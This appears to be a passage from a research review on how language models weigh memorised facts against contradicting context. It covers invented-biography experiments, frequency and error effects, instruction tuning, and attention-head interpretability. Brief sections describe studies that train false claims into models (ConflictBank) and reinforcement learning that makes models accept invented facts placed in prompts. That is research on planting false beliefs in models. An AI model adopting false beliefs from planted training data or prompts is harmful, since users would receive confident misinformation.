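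None of these experiments measures how often models follow context for facts. Chan and colleagues, for example, scored copying by comparing only the two labels in the sequence, so a model could be scored as copying even if it gave most of its probability to some other label.

### Biographies of invented people

The biographies that Kim and colleagues used go back to *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which generated profiles of 100,000 invented people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) explains that such data is appealing because researchers control it completely, yet it is varied enough that a model trained on it seems to learn facts by mechanisms similar to those of large language models.

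Kim and colleagues invented 50,000 people for training and another 50,000 for testing. Each had a random name and four random facts: birth date, birth city, university and field of study. A paragraph about a person stated all four facts, in varying order and wording. The test questions used wordings that never appeared in training, so a model couldn't answer by completing a memorised sentence. The model had eight layers and was smaller than the smallest GPT-2. One training run took four to six hours on a single GPU, which made it practical to train many versions on different text.

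Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model in three ways, with prompts about 200 randomly chosen people. To test recall, they gave it an unfinished sentence about a person from the training text, without context. To test the use of context, they asked about a person absent from the training text and supplied a paragraph about that person along with paragraphs about two others. To create a conflict between memory and context, they supplied a paragraph about a person from the training text but replaced the facts with random alternatives. They counted how often the model gave the original fact and how often it gave the replacement.

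This avoids two problems with real entities. All the facts in the paragraph are random, so no leftover detail supports the original answer the way the Washington Monument did in the edited passage about London. The false facts are also no more absurd for people who appear often in the training text than for people who appear rarely.

### Repetition, errors and uneven frequency

Kim and colleagues first varied whether a training document repeated its facts. In one version, each document had a single paragraph per person. In the other, it had two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. With single paragraphs, the model learned to recall facts but not to use context, because the text before a fact never helped to predict it. With repetition, it learned to use context first and to recall facts later. When the context contradicted a memorised fact, this model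 consistently followed the context, although it gave the correct memorised values an average probability of 0.998 when it had no context.

Next, they replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the facts in the first paragraph about a person with incorrect ones and left the second paragraph correct. Even with 1% errors, the model first followed the context and later switched to memory.

A calculation shows why so few errors are enough to favour memory over copying. When the model predicts a person's birth city in the second paragraph, training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct city. A model that relies on copying does best if it gives the city from the first paragraph a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the other 199 cities. Its average penalty is then about 0.11 nats, nearly all of it from the 1% of cases in which the copied city is wrong.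 A model that gives the correct city a probability of 0.997 from memory, the average Kim and colleagues measured after training with 1% errors, has a penalty of about 0.003 nats. Without errors, copying has no penalty, so training does not favour memory.

But the errors also made the model worse at using context for people it had never encountered. Every person in this text appeared equally often, and the model eventually learned all of them well, so it rarely benefited from copying and gradually lost the ability. The researchers then gave the people Zipf frequencies with an exponent of 1. Memory was still unreliable for rare people, which kept copying useful. If the model recalls a rare person's city with a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 nats, far more than if it copies the city from context. The table shows how often, at the end of training, the model correctly used a paragraph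 about an unseen person.

| Errors in first paragraphs | Equal frequencies | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

The exponent mattered here too. At 0.5, the model gradually lost its ability to use context, while at 2, most people appeared too rarely for it to learn their facts. When the data covered 100,000 or 200,000 people, all appearing equally often, the model never developed reliable recall. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity, but if they kept the number of training steps the same, each person also appeared half or a quarter as often.

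They conclude that a model needs repetition, some errors and uneven frequencies in its training text to learn when to use memory and when to use context. But errors may not be necessary if training is longer. Singh and colleagues saw a shift from copying the context to using memory without any errors in the training data, but only after training for much longer than earlier work had. The model trained on error-free biographies might also have shifted to memory if it had trained for more than 16,000 steps, but the two tasks differ too much to tell.

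### Frequent, rare and unseen people

With 1% errors and Zipf frequencies, the model gave its memorised answer in 97.0% of conflicts about frequent people and the context's answer in 1.75%. Results for the least frequent 5% of people appear only as curves, which show the model following the context throughout training. The model has no memorised answers about people absent from training, so the context can't conflict with them. The closest figure for these people is the 84.0% in the table, which measures only whether the model can find an answer in its context.

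Frequency alone did not produce this pattern. When the text had Zipf frequencies but no errors, the model gave the memorised answer in only 19.5% of conflicts about frequent people and the context's answer in 69.5%. The model learned from the errors that context could be wrong, and frequency determined for which people its memory was more reliable than the context.

The model had some knowledge of rare people. If each training sequence contained one document, someone in the least frequent 5% appeared in about 11 documents, compared with at least 216 for someone in the most frequent 5%. The model also recalled facts about rare people more often in the closed-book test than it kept to them when the context contradicted them, so in some cases it had memorised the answer and still followed the context. Studies of page views struggle to show this, because models often have no memorised answer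 about obscure entities.

The experiment also supports the idea that frequency makes a model favour memory by raising its confidence. The more often a person appeared in the training text, the higher the probability the model gave to the correct facts without context. When the context contradicted a memorised answer, the model kept that answer more often if it had given it a higher probability. Kim and colleagues did not check whether frequency still mattered among facts the model recalled with equal confidence.

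The constructed text also does not separate the three kinds of training frequency. Every paragraph about a person gives the name and all four facts, so the counts of names, pairs and claims rise together. Researchers could separate these counts by adding paragraphs that mention some people without stating where they were born.

### Contradictory claims in training

Kim and colleagues replaced facts with random alternatives, so no single false claim became common. Natural errors are different because people repeat popular misconceptions. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) explains why the spread of false claims matters when measuring a model's preference for the truth. If half the statements about Poland's capital name Warsaw and the other half are split equally among ten other cities, a model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give Warsaw a probability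 of 50% and each other city 5%. Warsaw would easily win a comparison with any one of those cities, even though correct and false statements were equally common overall.

The study used a measure that corrects for this, and trained models on text in which correct and contradictory answers were equally frequent. A model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer to random errors 59.0% of the time, while models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance on the main set of texts. Training frequency is therefore not the only influence on which claim a model memorises, even when the text contains no other obvious clue to the truth.

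In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained contradictory claims into models that had already learned real facts. They took facts from Wikidata, replaced the answers, and had Llama 3 70B write supporting passages in the style of Wikipedia, books or news. They then continued training three models on 1.06 billion tokens each, mixing original and conflicting passages in ratios of 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3. A control version of each model was trained only on original passages.

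With the 2:1 mix, the share of original answers in the closed-book test fell by 41.5% in a Llama model and 37.6% in Mistral 7B, and larger proportions of conflicting text reduced it further. The Llama model is Llama 3 8B in the paper's description of the set-up but Llama 2 7B in its results. When the prompt contained a passage supporting the original answer, the models chose that answer as often as before, so the training had damaged their memory but not their ability to use context.

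Weaker memory should also make a model follow a conflicting passage more often. In Qwen1.5-4B, the only model tested for this, the rate rose from 97.5% to 98.4% with the 2:1 mix, but it was already close to 100%. The starting rate was lower in a test that supplied one passage for each answer. When the conflicting passage came last, the model chose that passage's answer 77.5% of the time without conflicting training text and 82.1% with it, a small increase.

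*ConflictBank* is less precise about frequency than the biographies are. The total amount of text stayed the same, so adding false claims meant removing true ones, and the 2:1 mix had a third fewer original passages than the control. Some of the added claims also did not really contradict the originals. One type gave the new answer a future date, such as a claim that Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035, and another concerned a different person with the same name.

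### From invented people to real models

To find out whether real models develop in the same order, Kim and colleagues tested versions of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B saved during training. They used countries and their capitals, with 100 invented pairs to test the use of context. Both models learned to use context before they could reliably recall capitals. When context and memory conflicted, both models first followed the context and then shifted towards memory. Like the small model trained with Zipf frequencies, Pythia also remained good at using context for the invented countries.

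The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same features of the text were responsible, because nobody varied the errors or the skew in Pythia's training text. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational. The test also did not separate frequent countries from rare ones.

The rates also depend on the test. Kim and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B gave the memorised capital in 87% of conflicts at the end of training, but a replication by Fouilhé and colleagues measured 34% for the same model. The replication used different prompts and allowed ten new tokens, while Kim and colleagues looked for the capital in up to 64. In Kim and colleagues' study, reliance on memory increased with the size of the Pythia model up to 6.9 billion parameters, but in the replication it fell after 2.8 billion.

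The direction of the effect carries over best to other models. More appearances can cause a model to follow its memory over its context when the training text sometimes contradicts itself. The percentages do not carry over, because they depend on the model's capacity, the length of training and the errors in the text. Frequency may also matter less in a much larger model that stores even rare facts firmly, as Qwen3-Base-14B may do. The invented people also lack most of the related information that surrounds a real fact. Text about Warsaw's parliament and embassies, for example, supports Warsaw as Poland's capital, so whether a model rejects London depends on more than how often the correct claim appeared in training.

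Post-training can then reverse the preference a model developed. Kim and colleagues compared the final versions of Pythia and OLMo with versions trained on Tulu, a collection of instructions and responses:

| Model | Memorised answer, before | Context's answer, before | Memorised answer, after | Context's answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% | 5.3% | 18.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% | 38.9% | 21.4% | 71.6% |

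The researchers produced such changes in their small models by varying only the errors in the training text. They trained a finished model for another 500 steps on text about 1,000 people. A model first trained on text with errors relied less on memory after further training on error-free text. A model first trained on error-free text relied more on memory after further training on text with errors, especially for facts it recalled with confidence. The researchers suggest that developers could include more errors in the training text for systems that search the open web, and fewer for systems that rely on carefully checked legal or medical databases.

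Instruction training does not always make models favour context, as the differences between model families in the capitals test also showed. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that models relied on context more at first, then less as instruction training continued. The table compares only the start and end of training, so it can't show a rise and fall like this. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out another difference: the training examples in *Context-Parametric Inversion* did not come with supporting text.

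### Training with the answer in the prompt

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such supporting text by training Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on about 29,000 instructions, once with relevant passages and once without. When answering questions from supplied text, the models trained with passages were on average 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate across 11 datasets. On a version of Natural Questions in which the passages contradict the known answers, the gain was 12 to 21 points. When given no passage to answer from, these models were less accurate than the ones trained without passages.

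The researchers also trained models on false answers. Models trained without supporting passages memorised the false answers more strongly and forgot more of their original knowledge than models trained with supporting passages. So the effect of a claim in training depends on whether the model has to recall it or can copy it from nearby text, as well as on how often it appears. This agrees with the biography results, where only the first mention of a fact forced the model to recall it.

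Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, found a similar trade-off in larger and smaller models. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, with none, four or all of them from the relevant subject. Training with a larger number of relevant documents made the models more accurate when the test documents supported the correct answer, but less accurate without documents and more likely to be misled when the documents supported a wrong answer. Because every question came with eight documents, the amount of text can't explain these differences.

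The researchers also varied the length of text that a model could use at once in its original training. They trained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books, divided into sections of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on questions without supporting text was highest with sections of about 2,048 tokens and fell as the sections became longer. The decline disappeared when they kept the longer sections but removed the distant context. They have not tested this in larger models.

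Their explanation is that a model has less need to store information it can find in the text it is given. They prove that a longer text never increases the minimum a model must store to reach a given accuracy, since the model could always ignore the extra text. The proof does not show that a model will store less. In their tests on simple rule-learning tasks, adding more worked examples to each training prompt made models rely more on the examples for two tasks but had little effect on two others.

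Following context also appears to be a general skill that a model can learn from one set of claims and apply to another. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on invented facts placed in their prompts, then measured how often the models treated 50 facts from other sources as true without attributing them to the prompt. The rate rose from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after training on 4,000. The training facts did not repeat the test facts, so a model can become more willing to accept a claim in its prompt even when that claim appears no more often in training.

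Developers may want a model to use supplied text well and still answer from memory when there is none. Lee and colleagues found that a single model balanced these abilities best when half its training examples included passages and half did not. Using two separately trained models and choosing between them according to whether a passage was available worked slightly better, with an average accuracy of 56.7% compared with 55.6%. However, the study assumed that the passages were reliable. Because the choice depends only on whether a passage is present, a question with a false passage would go to the model more likely to follow it.

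## Measurements inside the network

The usual explanation for the effect of training frequency is that a model stores a frequently stated fact more strongly, so it is more likely to answer from memory when the context disagrees. Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers and output probabilities, which don't show which parts of the network cause this. With open models, researchers can measure how much individual parts of the network contribute to each answer, then change those parts and see whether the answer changes.

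### How the scores add up

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the prompt and updates these lists layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the list at each position separately. Heads and blocks add their outputs to the list, so it is a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into a score for every possible next token. Raising one token's score by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by *e* (about 2.7).

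This lets researchers convert a single head's output into scores and see how much it added to "Warsaw" and to "London". The difference between the two shows which answer the head favours. The numbers below are invented:

| Part of the network | Added to Warsaw | Added to London | Warsaw minus London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that recalls the capital | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Head that copies from the prompt | 0 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
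| Head that suppresses copying | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Everything else | +4.0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |

Warsaw's logit is higher by 0.5, which gives it odds of about 1.6 to 1. The first and third heads contribute equally to this difference, but only the first retrieves anything from memory.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced recall when the context did not conflict with memory, using 15 countries and 15 wordings. In the smallest, 12-layer GPT-2, two late heads carried the country's name to the final token, and a feed-forward block then pushed the resulting sum towards the capital. One of the two heads could also map some countries to their capitals by itself.

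### One head in Pythia-1.4B

Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that determined which capital the model gave on their false-capital prompts. They measured each of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads on 100 prompts where the model had given the memorised capital and 100 where it had given the false one. They found a "memory head" in layer 15 that consistently favoured the memorised capital. Multiplying its output by −0.7, which reverses its contribution, raised context answers across all the prompts from 26% to 86% (the paper's abstract gives 88%) and reduced memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

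About a third of that rise came from answers that had previously named neither city. Most of those had only repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Reversing the head also raised the share of answers that began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" from 13% to 91%, so the model was now repeating the prompt's sentence along with its city.

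The opposite change, increasing memorised answers, was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised them only from 43% to 50%, and weakening a head that favoured the context did no better. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention heads alone may not be enough, because feed-forward blocks also store facts. The changes also transferred poorly to CounterFact, a collection of false statements about many subjects, where they reduced both memorised and context answers and produced more answers that matched neither. This may be because the memory head's weights mainly affected geographical words.

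### Recall or less copying?

Despite its name, a "memory head" can favour the memorised answer without recalling the fact. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), the GPT-2 heads that favoured the true answer mostly attended to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its score, like the third head in the table above. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the analysis and found the same.

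Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether such heads suppress false statements in particular or copying in general. Their prompts first stated a falsehood, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian", then began the same sentence again. When they multiplied two GPT-2 heads' attention to the false answer by 10, true answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. They then replaced the false statements with true ones. Strengthening heads that acted only on falsehoods should have made no difference, but with the same tenfold increase GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. So did Pythia-6.9B, whose other answers were mostly "the" or "also". The heads therefore seem to suppress copying whether the statement is true or not.

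Some of GPT-2's apparent recall was copying too. In 62% of its prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Apple A5" contains the name of its developer. With these heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts and 23% of the rest. The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that Pythia recalled more.

These results make the head in Pythia-1.4B harder to interpret. In the invented example, multiplying either the recalling head or the suppressing head by −0.7 puts London ahead by the same 2.05 points. Reversing a suppressing head would make it promote copying, which would fit the change in wording that Yu and colleagues saw. The geographical words don't show which type of head it is, because that analysis identifies the words a head affects but not whether it raises or lowers their scores. Campregher and colleagues tested other models, so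 this head could still be a recalling one.

### Heads that change roles

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided the influential attention heads in later layers into memory heads and context heads. Removing context heads increased models' use of memory by 44.0%, and removing memory heads increased their use of context by 38.5%.

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed that this division is not fixed. They gave Google's Gemma-2b false claims about capitals, first as a single sentence and then as a coherent passage. The table shows how the probabilities changed when they removed each of four heads, chosen because removing them had helped the context's answer most in the single-sentence test.

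| Head removed | Context's answer, one sentence | Context's answer, passage | Memorised answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect on whether the model followed memory or context, probably because a head's output depends on the running sum that reaches it, and a passage changes that sum. The paper calls all four context heads, although a head whose removal makes the model follow the context more would normally count as a memory head.

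The same dependence explains why the effects of changing several heads don't add up. With a false passage in the prompt, removing the most helpful head raised the probability of the memorised capital from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues got around this by choosing only heads that helped in every type of conflict and running the model twice. They recorded those heads' outputs in the first run and added scaled copies in the second. Averaged over six kinds of fact, Gemma's accuracy with false passages rose from 0.2% to 73.4%. They had chosen the heads using only four examples, all about capitals, yet the method also worked for athletes, authors and companies. The poor transfer that Yu and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the head they chose. The method doesn't determine whether a passage is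 reliable, since the researchers decide in advance which source the model should favour.

### Where the two answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues looked at whole layers instead of attention heads. They used the model's final step to convert the running sum after each layer into probabilities, as if no layers remained, and compared the probabilities of the two capitals. They averaged the results over 500 prompts per condition in all 31 models. In every model family, the two probabilities clearly diverged only in the second half of the network.

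This shows when the preference becomes readable, which may be later than when it forms. Earlier layers could hold the relevant information in a form that the final conversion can't read. The averages also combine frequent and rare countries, so they don't show whether the memorised answer emerges earlier or more strongly for the frequent ones.

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, traced copying in Atlas, a model that its developers trained together with a search component. They used causal mediation analysis, which moves part of one run's internal state into another. For example, they ran Atlas on a context that correctly named Tehran as Iran's capital and on a copy that named Rome. They saved the state at one token and layer from the false run, inserted it into the true run, and measured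 the shift towards Rome:

indirect effect = ln [p(Rome) / p(Tehran)] with the inserted state − ln [p(Rome) / p(Tehran)] without it

Nearly all of the effect came from the token for the false answer, and more of it passed through feed-forward blocks than through attention. In a second experiment, Farahani and Johansson kept the false answer and disrupted the words for the country or the relation ("capital of"). Restoring these words had the largest effect in the early layers, and in later layers the effect shifted to the answer. They conclude that Atlas first checks whether the context is relevant and then copies from it.

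The check for whether the context is relevant to the question appears to be loose. When asked for Sweden's capital, the model still answered "Stockholm" after a sentence calling Milan the capital of Italy. But after a sentence saying only that Milan became well known in Sweden, it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98.

Atlas copied from most false contexts, even though the researchers kept only questions it could answer correctly unaided. This may be because it was trained with retrieved passages, and the researchers caution that ordinary models given search results might behave differently. About 300 of the questions came from PopQA, but the researchers didn't compare popular subjects with obscure ones.

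### The missing link to frequency

For training frequency to act through recall, facts seen more often in training would have to produce a stronger recall signal, and that signal would have to make the model keep its memorized answer when the context contradicts it. There is evidence for each step separately.

For the first step, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 factual questions without any context. The researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the final token and measured how much the output changed. They classed a wrong answer as unconnected to the subject if blocking attention changed the output less than it did, on average, for correct answers. In the Llama model, these answers made up 94% of responses about the subjects with the fewest page views and 34% about those with the most. The internal representation of the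 subject was also about 5% weaker in the middle layers for these answers.

Recall therefore seems to depend more on the subject's name when the subject is popular. But another 14% of answers about the most popular subjects also depended strongly on the name and were wrong, like the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. A strong recall signal could therefore make a model keep a wrong answer even when the context contradicts it.

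*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* used counts from the training text instead of page views. It tested whether one simple formula could turn a model's representation of a subject into the right answer, for relations such as a company and its chief executive. The formula worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation appeared together about 1,000 times on average for the larger OLMo model, or about 4,000 times for the smaller one. These are averages for whole relations, not counts for individual facts. Recall also doesn't always need such a formula. The larger model named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the formula worked in only 44% of cases and stars appeared with their constellations only about 21 times on average. Neither study included a conflicting context.

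Yu and colleagues came closest to a direct test. After they reversed the memory head, a country's frequency no longer affected the answers, whereas strengthening the context head left the frequency effect in place. This could mean that frequency affects answers through the memory head, but only 4% of answers were still the memorised ones, so frequency had little left to influence. Almost any change strong enough to make the model copy nearly every false capital would have the same result. Because they had drawn their 200 prompts evenly from the ten frequency groups, they could have run a better test by checking whether the memory head favoured the memorised capital more strongly for frequent countries, but they didn't report this.

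Li and colleagues provide a theoretical link. In a simplified two-layer transformer, they prove that the memorised answer wins when

*e*^(attention to the subject) × strength of the stored fact > *e*^(attention to the context's answer) × strength of copying

Suppose the two attention values are 1.5 and 2, and both strengths are 1. The left side is 4.5 and the right side is 7.4, so the model follows the context. Doubling the strength of the stored fact raises the left side to 9.0, and the model follows memory instead. Li and colleagues note that the number of training examples influences these values, citing the frequency results for capitals. But their construction gives every fact the same strength, so the proof doesn't show that a frequent fact is stronger than a rare one.

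No published study appears to have measured how the recall signal varies with training frequency or popularity when the context contradicts the recalled fact. *MemoReason* compares familiar with invented names but explicitly leaves the internal mechanism open. The claim that frequency works by strengthening recall is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

Stronger recall of Warsaw also can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why the models adopted frequent false capitals less often than rare ones. Something must also affect how the models treat the false answer. Possible causes include heads that suppress copying and what the models have learned about London.

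The small models trained on invented biographies would suit a direct test, because the researchers controlled how often each person appeared in training. When the context contradicted a memorised birthplace, they could measure separately how much the network raised the score of the memorised city and how much it lowered the score of the city in the context. If recall explains why the model keeps its memorised answer more often for frequent people, the first measurement should grow with frequency. The researchers could then amplify the recall signal for a rare person to the level typical of a frequent one and see whether the model kept its memorised answer as often.
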